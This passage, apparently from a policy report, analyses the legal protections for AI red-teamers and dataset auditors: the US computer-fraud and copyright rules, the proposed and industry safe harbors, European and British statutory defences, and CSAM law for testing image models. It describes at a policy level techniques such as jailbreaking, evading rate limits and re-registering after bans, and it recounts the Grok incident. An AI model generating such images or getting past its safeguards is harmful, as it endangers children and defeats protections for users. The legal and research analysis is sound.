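The Justice Department's policy restrains only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, and states have their own hacking laws. In October 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website and told the state before publishing. The county prosecutor took four months to decide against charging him. The Justice Department can also change its policy at any time, and it usually has five years to bring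 charges, so a later administration could prosecute research that this one would not.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law in 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The law led Niels Ferguson to withhold the flaw he found in Intel's video encryption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, grants temporary exemptions, including one for good-faith security research.

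In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for another exemption, for "'trustworthiness' research on AI systems", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). It would have covered tests for bias and other harmful output that may not count as security research. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protection, but the Librarian refused the exemption.

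The reason for the refusal helped researchers more than the result suggests. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explain that the Copyright Office saw no need for an exemption partly because section 1201 doesn't apply to three common techniques:

- using jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting round limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time.

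If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for one of these, she can now quote the Copyright Office in reply. She still lacks the certainty of an exemption, because a court could read the law differently. The clarification also concerns only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban is no safer under the CFAA than before.

Some testing still carries legal risk. Suppose a researcher breaks the encryption on an image model in a phone app so she can study it. The existing exemption may cover her if she is looking for a security hole, but probably not if she wants to know whether the model sexualises pictures of women, even though she breaks the same encryption in both cases.

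The U.S. Copyright Office has already begun the next proceeding that could close that gap. On 28 October 2026 it proposed renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research among the renewal requests, so that exemption looks safe until October 2030. The office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, but its summary doesn't show whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters have to submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would take effect in October 2027.

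### Personal data in a public dataset

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), copying and searching personal data both count as processing it, even if the data is already public. A finder who searches a public dataset for medical records therefore needs a legal ground, even if she bypasses no access controls and signs no contract. This is usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and for health records she needs a stricter ground as well. The GDPR relaxes some duties for scientific research with proper safeguards. For instance, she does not have to notify everyone in a dataset if that would take disproportionate effort. Regulators can order her or her university to stop and can fine them, and the people in the data can claim compensation.

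This gives the researcher who found the clinic's 412 messages a legal reason to do what good practice already recommends. She should take no more records than her estimate requires and delete her copies once the maintainer has confirmed the problem.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people in de-identified data. Someone who does so to test whether the de-identification works has a defence if they act in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and tell the regulator or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours where feasible. The defence could protect someone who checks whether the blurred faces in CommonPool are still recognisable, if a court accepts that blurring counts as de-identification.

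### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two separate promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue a researcher who follows the company's disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend her account or otherwise block her work. They separated the two because a company that gives up its right to sue can still end a research project, without any legal action, by closing an account.

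The proposed legal promise has four commitments. The company would make no claim under section 1201, treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, waive any conflicting terms of service, and say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sued her. Under the technical promise, the company would not restrict research on the grounds that it might hurt the company's interests. It would also provide independent review of access requests, a transparent appeal against suspensions, and reinstatement for wrongly penalised researchers.

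More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But as of February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still knew of no major developer that offered comprehensive protection (*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025). The table combines their findings with those of the 2024 survey.

| Developer | Research it protected or allowed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research | Unclear scope |
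| Anthropic | Security, and rewards for jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects | In 2024, it reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith |
| Cohere | Stress tests and attacks on its API, with proper disclosure | No explicit legal promise |
| Google | Security | Nothing for wider safety research |
| Meta | Security | Meta alone decided who had acted in good faith |
| Inflection and Midjourney | None | Not applicable |

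OpenAI added its clause on academic safety research after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, so the proposal had some effect. Progress since then has been slow. Johnson reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic kept fairly tight control of outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and ran a separate programme to which researchers could apply for access. Anthropic's disclosure policy asked finders to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability, and to coordinate with the company on when to publish. IBM's February 2025 policy is also limited to security research (IBM, 2025).

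Anthropic's policy requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws at all times. This makes its safe harbor much less reassuring, because a researcher needs one mainly when she isn't sure her testing is lawful.

### HackerOne's framework, clause by clause

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that its customers can adopt.

It opens by declaring good-faith AI research authorised. Access without authorisation is part of the definition of a CFAA offence, so the owner's permission weakens a prosecutor's case even though the prosecutor has made no commitment not to prosecute.

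The protection covers research on a system the company owns or controls if the research is "reported to us while this program is active". The reporting condition leaves a gap for researchers who have run tests but not yet written them up, or who found nothing to report.

The company promises to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. It also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypassed technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information.

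The statement improves on the Justice Department's policy mainly in how it defines good faith. The definition includes testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would cover the companion chatbot. The statement also lists conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. Anyone unsure whether a test qualifies should ask first.

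The last limit is that the company can't authorise research on other companies' systems, and those companies aren't bound.

HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, adds two good rules: a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. Neither rule appears in the safe harbor statement, so a researcher in a dispute would have to argue that the guidance applies too. Under the guidance, adopting the safe harbor doesn't expand the range of products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge while excluding its main model.

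The statement provides nearly all of the legal safe harbor described in the 2024 proposal, but little of the technical one. It waives the usage policy, which removes the usual ground for a ban. But if an automated filter closes a researcher's account, which is the more likely problem, the statement offers no appeal and no promise to restore it.

Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have not necessarily adopted the AI safe harbor. Before testing, a finder should check the programme's page for the badge and save a dated copy of the terms.

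### Where a company's promise ends

Suppose a student tests a homework app that runs on another company's model. The app's maker has adopted HackerOne's safe harbor wording, but the model's developer has not. Her prompts break the developer's usage policy, so the developer could block her or cut off the app. The safe harbor requires the app's maker to speak up for her only if someone takes legal action, which doesn't include a ban.

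GitHub, which hosts software and some datasets, has a partial solution. If a report to its bug-reporting programme affects another company, GitHub may share the substance of the report with that company, but only after GitHub has notified the researcher and the company has promised not to sue. GitHub shares the researcher's name only with her written permission. Coordinators and AI developers could easily copy this approach. It works when a report affects one or two companies, but a dataset can involve millions of parties.

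No private party can grant a complete safe harbor for auditing a dataset like CommonPool, whose 12.8 billion entries point to images on other people's websites. CommonPool's makers can waive their own terms, Hugging Face can promise not to close an auditor's account, and each website's owner can let the auditor download its images. But none of them can waive a photographer's copyright or the privacy rights of the person in the photograph, and nobody could collect permission from everyone who holds such rights.

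Only a legislature can protect researchers from these risks, and the EU has already done so for one of them. Its 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer for scientific research, and no contract can take that right away. A university team could rely on this right, but Mark Russo, the app developer who lost his Google account over NudeNet, could not have because he was not a research organisation.

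Maintainers can probably protect auditors better by publishing good metadata than by making any written promise. An auditor who works from captions, hashes and other metadata, as LAION did when it cleaned LAION-5B, never visits the websites and copies far less personal data, although captions and web addresses can contain personal data too.

### Ten state bills and no safe harbor

Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills came from seven states, and four were already law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor. The review was about security researchers who use AI models as tools, which is a narrower subject than testing the models themselves.

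The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic misuse of their models, often including cyberattacks. Disclose.io worries that this gives developers another reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking, even from someone whom a system's owner has hired to test it. Bills in Michigan and Illinois refer to any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" without specifying that the access must be unauthorised. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system, so a permitted test falls outside the definition.

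The thresholds are more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test comes near them. Disclose.io replies that developers' filters respond to what a capability could lead to, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The filters also existed before the bills, so it would be hard to show that any particular refusal was due to a bill. It matters more to finders that legislators wrote detailed duties for developers but did nothing for the outsiders who could check whether developers meet them.

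*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) called for federal protection. Congress has not enacted any.

### Statutory defences abroad

Belgium and Portugal have gone further and written protection for security researchers into law. The United Kingdom plans to.

| | Belgium | Portugal | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2023, revised in 2024 | Enacted in December 2025 | Security minister announced plans for a defence in December 2025 |
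| Whom to tell | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, within 24 hours, with a full report within 72 | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, immediately | Not settled when announced |
| Main limits | No intent to harm, and nothing beyond what is needed to prove the flaw | No profit beyond normal pay, and no phishing, malware or disruption | "Certain safeguards" |
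| Afterwards | No publication without the centre's consent | Delete any data obtained within 10 days of the fix | Not settled when announced |

These defences block prosecutions as well as private complaints, which no company can do, and they don't require the system owner's agreement. In exchange, the researcher gives up some control. Belgium's rule on publication has no time limit, and CERT's early practice of waiting for a fix had the same problem. A Belgian researcher who sets a 60-day deadline and publishes when it passes may lose her protection.

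The laws are also written for systems that someone can break into and repair. Portugal's 10-day period starts when the flaw is fixed, but a dataset that has been copied is never fixed. A model that flatters suicidal users is not obviously a vulnerable computer system. Belgium's and Portugal's laws would probably help a finder who takes over an AI agent's session or tries a leaked key, but would do little for one who measures harmful answers or audits photographs.

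### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code for the most capable AI models comes closer to what Longpre and his co-authors proposed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks developers to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing, which covers lawsuits and account bans in one sentence. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

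- they don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- they don't intentionally misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law, and they delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
- they don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety;
- they don't use findings to threaten anyone, though publishing on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat;
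- they follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. This is shorter than Transluce's 60 days. For dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, the exception could still allow an indefinite delay.

The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on such models began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

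The promise's main weakness is that it doesn't clearly protect anyone except the evaluators developers choose, under criteria the developers write themselves. It therefore protects an organisation like Transluce better than a student who finds a flaw by chance. Developers also need not give evaluators this access at all for a model they can show is about as safe as an established one.

### Would bad actors claim good faith?

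The usual objection to any safe harbor is that criminals would use it. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could say she was testing the safeguards, and the company couldn't be sure whether that was true.

Supporters answer that protection should depend on what a person did. Under the rules that Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors propose, a researcher tests only permitted systems, promptly reports what she finds, and keeps it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she runs into other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies. An extortionist or a data thief breaks these rules, whatever she says about her motives. The company or a court would check the researcher's conduct afterwards. Acts that are crimes in themselves, most clearly generating sexual images of children, would remain crimes whatever a company promised.

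Checking afterwards whether testing was done in good faith works well for lawsuits, which are filed after the testing anyway. It works less well for account bans, because a company has to decide quickly and often from the prompts alone. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking, and 20 belong to genuine researchers. All 20 appeal, and so do 200 people who falsely claim to be researchers. If reviewers accept 90% of the genuine appeals and 5% of the false ones, 18 researchers and 10 impostors get their accounts back. More than a third of the successful appeals would be fraudulent, but the company would still keep out about 99% of the 980 people it was right to suspend.

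Ten people posing as researchers are tolerable if the worst they can do is make a chatbot swear, but not if they could get instructions for biological weapons, because reviewing their conduct afterward can't take the instructions back. Registration in advance is better for such subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers, issue them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's user data.

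Registration favours people with institutions behind them, and a company could leave its critics' institutions off the list, so requiring it for all testing would be a mistake. A finder who wants to see whether a homework app insults its users should be able to start right away and justify her testing later if someone objects. Her testing will be easier to justify if she emails the company or a colleague a short, dated plan before she starts, because someone only posing as a researcher is unlikely to have written one.

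## What legal protection do people who check for child sexual abuse material need?

A dated plan protects someone who handles CSAM much less. Larry Matthews, an American radio journalist, said he had received and sent such images online while researching a story. A federal judge refused to let him use that as a defence, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2000. The same year, English judges considered the case of Antony Atkins, a university lecturer who said he had collected images for research. English law excuses possession for a "legitimate reason", and the judges accepted that research could be one. But they told courts to treat the claim sceptically and to ask whether a genuine researcher had any alternative to possessing the images.

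Courts can't easily tell a sincere researcher from an offender who claims to be one, and another copy wrongs the child in the picture whatever the motive. It has also become harder to convince an English court that a researcher needed to possess the material. In 2000, researchers had to look at a collection to find out what was in it, but auditors can now often match hashes instead.

### What American prosecutors have to prove

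Section 2252A of the federal criminal code punishes people who *knowingly* possess, receive or distribute CSAM, or who knowingly access it with intent to view it. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in a closely related section to mean that the defendant must know the material is sexually explicit and shows a minor. Papers about AI sometimes describe CSAM offences as "strict liability", meaning that the prosecution need not prove a guilty state of mind. That is wrong for possession. It is closer to right for production, because most federal courts don't require proof that someone who filmed a child knew the child's age.

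A student who unsuspectingly downloads an image dataset containing CSAM commits no federal offence. Once her scanner flags a file, however, she has good reason to believe that she possesses an illegal image, and the offence does not depend on why she keeps it. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the child is under 12. Receiving or distributing an image carries at least five years.

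Congress provided one narrow defence to the possession charge, for someone who had fewer than three images and acted promptly and in good faith. She must either take reasonable steps to destroy each image, or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to the images. She must not let anyone other than law enforcement see them. If she emails one to the dataset's maintainer as proof, she loses the defence and may have committed the more serious offence of distribution.

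A limit of two images makes little sense for datasets. At NudeNet's rate of about one known or suspected abuse image in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 pictures would contain three on average and would exceed the limit about 56% of the time. The defence also discourages thorough checks, because an auditor who stops scanning after the first match is better protected than one who finishes and finds five.

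Online service providers follow different rules. They must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know it is on their services, but they don't have to search for it. The REPORT Act of 2024 also requires them to preserve the reported material for a year. Federal law limits civil claims and criminal charges against them over how they report and preserve it, unless they act maliciously or recklessly.

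Google or Hugging Face can rely on this immunity, but a student or a university research group that runs no online service can't. Anyone may send a tip to NCMEC, but that doesn't give them a provider's immunity. Even for providers, the immunity covers only the handling of reports, so it doesn't protect a company that deliberately makes its own model produce an illegal image for a test.

### Searching a dataset and testing a model

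Someone who searches a dataset for child sexual abuse material risks possessing existing images, while someone who tests whether a model can produce it risks creating new ones.

| What the finder does | Main federal risk |
|---|---|
| Compares hashes in a dataset's metadata with hashes of known images | Little or none, because she never has an image |
| Downloads pictures without suspecting that any are illegal | None, until she learns what they are |
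| Keeps a flagged file, or opens it to check | Possession, or access with intent to view |
| Sends the file to a maintainer or colleague | Distribution |
| Prompts an image model to see whether it will make such a picture | Production of an obscene image, or an attempt |
| Saves the result | Possession |

The protection in the second row weakens as news of a dataset spreads. Anyone who downloads a surviving copy of NudeNet after reading about the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's findings would struggle to claim that they suspected nothing.

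The law on generated pictures depends partly on whether they show a real child. If a picture shows a recognizable real child, federal law treats it as CSAM even if the abuse never happened. Pictures of invented children have some constitutional protection, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual material that involved no real child. Congress responded with section 1466A, which covers computer-generated images of minors if they are legally obscene. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the obscenity requirement narrows the statute but creates no safe harbor for pictures without a real child.

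In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man charged with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. The judge ruled that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but let the production charge stand. The government appealed the dismissal. The ruling offers little protection to a tester, who produces the image before she possesses it and probably works in an office or on a rented server.

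It is also unclear when a tester "knowingly" produces illegal images. If she enters 1,000 prompts hoping the model will refuse them all, she might argue that she never intended to make an image. But if she expects 2% of the prompts to succeed, she expects about 20 illegal images, and a prosecutor could argue that this counts as knowledge. No reported case seems to settle the question.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that researchers and developers who provide a generative model can face criminal charges over what its users create. A finder should therefore not release a modified model to show that the original is easy to misuse.

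### What an auditor can do now

An auditor can do much of the work of checking a dataset without handling any images. David Thiel's study of LAION-5B showed how to divide the work so that only an organisation entitled to view the images does so. An auditor with fewer connections than Thiel can look for hashes in the published metadata and ask a child protection organisation to compare them with its own list. The IWF also supplies matching tools, but its Image Intercept is for small businesses that want to protect a platform, so a student may not qualify.

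If the student from the beginning has already downloaded the files and her scanner flags one, she should leave it closed and not copy, upload or send it. She can report the dataset's name, the file's name and its hash to NCMEC or, in Britain, to the IWF. In the United States she should also tell the police or the FBI, because the small-number defence refers to a law enforcement agency and NCMEC is a nonprofit. If the scanner flags three or more files, she needs a lawyer's advice before she deletes anything. She can tell the dataset's maintainer that she has made a report and let the hotline identify the files.

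People who test models have much poorer substitutes. Thorn, the child safety nonprofit, suggests checking whether a model can make an ordinary picture of a child and a picture of a nude adult. If it can do both, it can probably combine them. This is a reasonable warning sign about the model's capabilities, but it doesn't show whether a commercial product's filters would block a request for the combination.

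A clean result from checking training data also doesn't guarantee much about what the model can produce. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports work by Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, on removing concepts from training data. Her team filtered out about 94% of the images of children, but the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and concerns a harmless picture, but it suggests that developers can't rely on filtering alone and need some way to check the finished model.

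Legal uncertainty deters even specialists from this research. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his organisation would do more of it if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection tools performs badly, its engineers have to wait for partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM to tell them why. Thorn isn't a neutral source, since it would benefit from a change in the law, but it also has more legal help and better contacts than nearly any independent researcher.

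### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbor

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wrote in a 2024 legal overview that generative models would soon make it much easier to create images indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse. She has since argued that Congress should let AI companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that testers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders do not accept those limits.

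Pfefferkorn's argument gained attention after 28 December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok generated and shared a picture of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes an apology that Grok wrote at a user's request. In a New York Times article that Newser summarised, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings and a law to protect responsible testing.

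She compared the situation with computer security, where the Justice Department waited until 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers, to tell prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers. In both fields, the law deters honest testers more than offenders, who are breaking it anyway. But a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM has made something illegal for anyone to keep, while a security researcher who breaks into a test account usually leaves nothing illegal behind. The 2022 definition of good faith would therefore not be enough, because a CSAM rule also has to specify where the test takes place, who sees the output and when it is destroyed.

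The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing a "comfort letter" that promises not to prosecute such tests. This would be quicker than passing a statute, but Pfefferkorn points out that a later administration could withdraw the letter. Withdrawal would be more dangerous here than in hacking cases, because most federal CSAM offences, including possession, have no time limit for prosecution. A court might refuse to convict someone who had relied on the letter, but few researchers would want to be the first to test this. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but these would not protect anyone who lacks the lawyers to negotiate one.

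States can offer less protection than the federal government. Mithani reports that some, including Arkansas, have exempted adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing CSAM. A tester in Arkansas must still obey federal law, and the state's exemption may not protect her under Texas law if she works with a colleague there.

A safe harbor also can't make a company want safer models. *Pixel Envy's Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model, since it markets Grok as "unfiltered". Congress could address this by requiring companies to test their models as well as permitting it. Pfefferkorn has also heard objections on Capitol Hill that a safe harbor helps big technology companies when they deserve punishment. She recommends a short, narrow bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate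 by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

### Two other American proposals

Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025. It covers datasets, which Pfefferkorn's proposal does not. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary guidance on how to find, remove and report known CSAM in training data. Developers and data collectors that followed the guidance would get limited protection from civil claims.

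This would address one of the main failures behind LAION-5B, whose makers had not consulted a child protection organisation. It would help outside auditors less, because a person who finds abuse images in somebody else's dataset mainly fears prosecution, which protection from lawsuits doesn't prevent. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

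*OpenAI's Child Protection Blueprint* (2026) asks state legislatures for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". It also asks them to cover AI-generated and altered material and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. If a state makes it a crime to try to generate this material, a tester could break the law with a prompt that the model refuses, so the state needs to exempt testers at the same time. The blueprint is a company's recommendation, so it would protect testers only if legislatures acted on it, and only from state charges.

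### Britain's testing defence

Britain has gone further and legislated for a defence for testers. Ministers proposed it in November 2025, and it appears in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution" if they created illegal images during their work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). IWF (2025) raised the same concern about images that testers create by accident.

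The UK Government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), emphasised that the IWF's reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. The number of images and videos in those reports fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, which is better evidence that the problem was getting worse.

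Section 111 protects nobody by itself. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that provide a defence for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The regulations can:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, and allow ministers to change, suspend or withdraw it;
- create criminal offences for breaking the conditions, punishable only with a fine;
- charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme.

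The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the fees would pay for authorising testers and checking that they meet the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but do not vote on individual authorisations. The Home Office considers those an administrative matter, because ministers may need to approve testers or change technical conditions quickly.

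The defence can cover many offences, including making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children. It also extends to extreme pornography and some intimate-image offences. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that an earlier draft covered only testing for CSAM, and that ministers had widened it to other harms and to text such as advice on grooming. This matters for testing chatbots because possessing a written guide to abusing children is a crime in Britain, even if a machine wrote it.

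The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026. By early December the Secretary of State appeared not to have used it, so British testers had no more protection than before. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government intends to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The institute and the Home Office are consulting experts on conditions to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect testers' wellbeing.

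### Does the British defence cover a dataset audit?

Section 111 defines testing by its purpose, which must be to investigate whether technology "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material, or to test whether the technology can be used to create such material or help create it. Activities "in connection with" such a test also count.

An auditor who checks whether LAION-5B contains abuse images is investigating what somebody put into a collection, and her findings would be the same if nobody ever trained a model on it. On a natural reading, the defence doesn't cover her, even though the list of offences includes the possession offence she is worried about.

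She has two counterarguments. If she examines training data to explain why a particular model produces illegal images, her search is probably "in connection with" a test of that model. If somebody has assembled a dataset to train models to make CSAM, she could argue that the dataset is technology for helping to create CSAM. The Act doesn't define "technology", so a court might agree. Neither argument would help with an ordinary research dataset that contains abuse images by mistake.

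Ministers could not easily fix this with regulations. Section 112 lets them change the list of offences, but they have no similar power over the definition of testing. Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to cover dataset audits expressly.

Until then, a British auditor depends on older defences. AISI describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts", which slightly overstates the law. A legitimate reason is a defence to possession, as the judges in Atkins's case accepted. But English courts treat a deliberate download as *making* an image, and the defence to making one is narrower. The person has to prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The IWF can make that case much more easily than a student whose main aim is to clean a dataset.

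### When a finder reports a model to its host

The same Act creates an offence that will affect how hosts respond to reports. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply something designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. None of these sections is in force yet. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. It cites a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

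A host that stores such a model for a user has a defence if it didn't know what the model was and removed it promptly once it did. A clear report from a finder can give the host that knowledge, so once the offence is in force, a host that ignores the report risks prosecution. No finder can put that much pressure on a company that ignores a report of personal data or bad science.

The finder should identify the model by its page and file hash, without downloading it. If she downloads it to confirm her suspicion, she possesses the model she is reporting. She could argue that she was helping to detect crime, but she would have to prove this.

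### The European Union

The EU has no direct counterpart to section 111. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise intentionally possessing, accessing or producing CSAM "without right". According to the directive's preamble, "without right" allows member states to provide defences, for instance for scientific purposes or for hotlines. Auditors in different member states may therefore face different rules for the same search, and they cannot assume that their own country has adopted such a defence.

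In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a replacement. It would cover AI-generated material more clearly and exempt organisations that act in the public interest against child sexual abuse, if national authorities have authorised them. In 2026 the IWF was still urging the EU to act, having found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of that year than in all of 2025. An exemption for authorised hotlines would make it easier for them to confirm suspicious files for other people, but it would not clearly allow a university to run its own tests.

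### The protections compared

| Protection | Who is covered | Which acts | Who authorises | Reporting and destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US small-number defence, in force | Anyone charged with possession | Possessing one or two images | Nobody | Destroy them, or report to law enforcement and give it access |
| US provider immunity, in force | Online service providers | Reporting and preserving CSAM found on their services | Nobody | Report to NCMEC and preserve for a year |
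| PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill | Developers and data collectors that follow federal guidance | Screening training data | Nobody in advance | Remove and report known images |
| Pfefferkorn's safe harbor, a proposal | AI companies' staff and contractors | Testing models | The company, by employing or hiring the tester | For Congress to decide |
| UK testing defence, awaiting regulations | People authorised by ministers | Testing whether technology can create prohibited material | The Secretary of State | For the regulations and conditions to decide |
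| EU directive of 2011, in force | Whoever national law exempts | Scientific and similar work, hotlines | Each member state | For national law to decide |

Someone who independently audits a dataset for CSAM fits only the first row and, in some countries, the last. The newer proposals focus on developers and models, which is understandable after the Grok incident. But outsiders found the abuse images in LAION-5B and NudeNet, and neither developers nor anyone in a government scheme had looked for them.

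A better rule would protect dataset auditors without requiring advance permission. It could extend the small-number defence to any number of images found while scanning a dataset, provided the auditor doesn't open them, stops using the files, reports them within a day or two, and then follows the authorities' instructions to delete them or hand them over. These conditions would distinguish auditors from collectors better than a limit on the number of images. Congress wrote the existing limit before anyone routinely downloaded a million images at once.

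### Would offenders hide behind it?

People who want child sexual abuse material could claim to be researchers to avoid prosecution. Mithani reports fears that offenders would pose as trust and safety staff to exploit a safe harbor. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors, and Britain will limit it to people whom ministers have approved. Under either rule, someone can't invent the excuse after the police have seized his computer, because he must already have had the job or the authorisation when he handled the material.

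An offender might also work for an approved organisation. Authorisation would give him access to the material, so it needs conditions that limit what he can do. The conditions could require testers to work only on machines that keep a log and block copying, with a second person present and automatic deletion at the end of each session. A fine for breaking these conditions may be too mild if a tester keeps images. The British regulations should therefore state that a tester who deliberately breaks the conditions loses the defence and faces the original charge.

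The reporting rule for dataset auditors limits misuse because a collector of child sexual abuse material who used it would have to tell the authorities about his collection within days and then give it up.

### Does each test harm the victims again?

Survivors have good reason to object when another group of strangers handles pictures of their abuse. For datasets, hash matching removes most of the need for new people to handle the pictures, and the analysts who confirm a match already handle such material in their work.

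Testing a model is harder to defend, because it can create abuse images that did not exist before. Some may resemble a real child, especially if the model was trained on photographs of that child. Testers can reduce this harm by never using a real child's name or photograph, having software classify each output and delete it before anyone sees it, and making as few images as possible.

Testers can often check a model while creating very few illegal images. To show with 95% confidence that a model produces such images on fewer than 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts without a single failure. If the model actually fails on 10% of prompts, running all 299 would create about 30 illegal images. Stopping at the first failure would create one, after ten prompts on average, and the model would already have failed the test. The tester would then have only a rough idea of the failure rate, but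 the developer doesn't need a precise figure to start repairs.

Some survivors may still think that one image is too many. The counterargument is that offenders run the same prompts without stopping, and a developer who learns of the failure first may be able to prevent thousands of images. This argument is persuasive for a hosted model, but with open weights it holds only before release, while the developer can still change the model or decide not to publish it. AISI acknowledges that tests before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people run on their own machines.

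### Would authorisation shut out independent researchers?

The proposed legal protections would probably exclude independent researchers, at least at first. Britain plans to approve a small number of organisations and may charge them fees. Under Pfefferkorn's design, an outsider would need a contract with the company whose model she wants to test, and the company could refuse to give its critics one.

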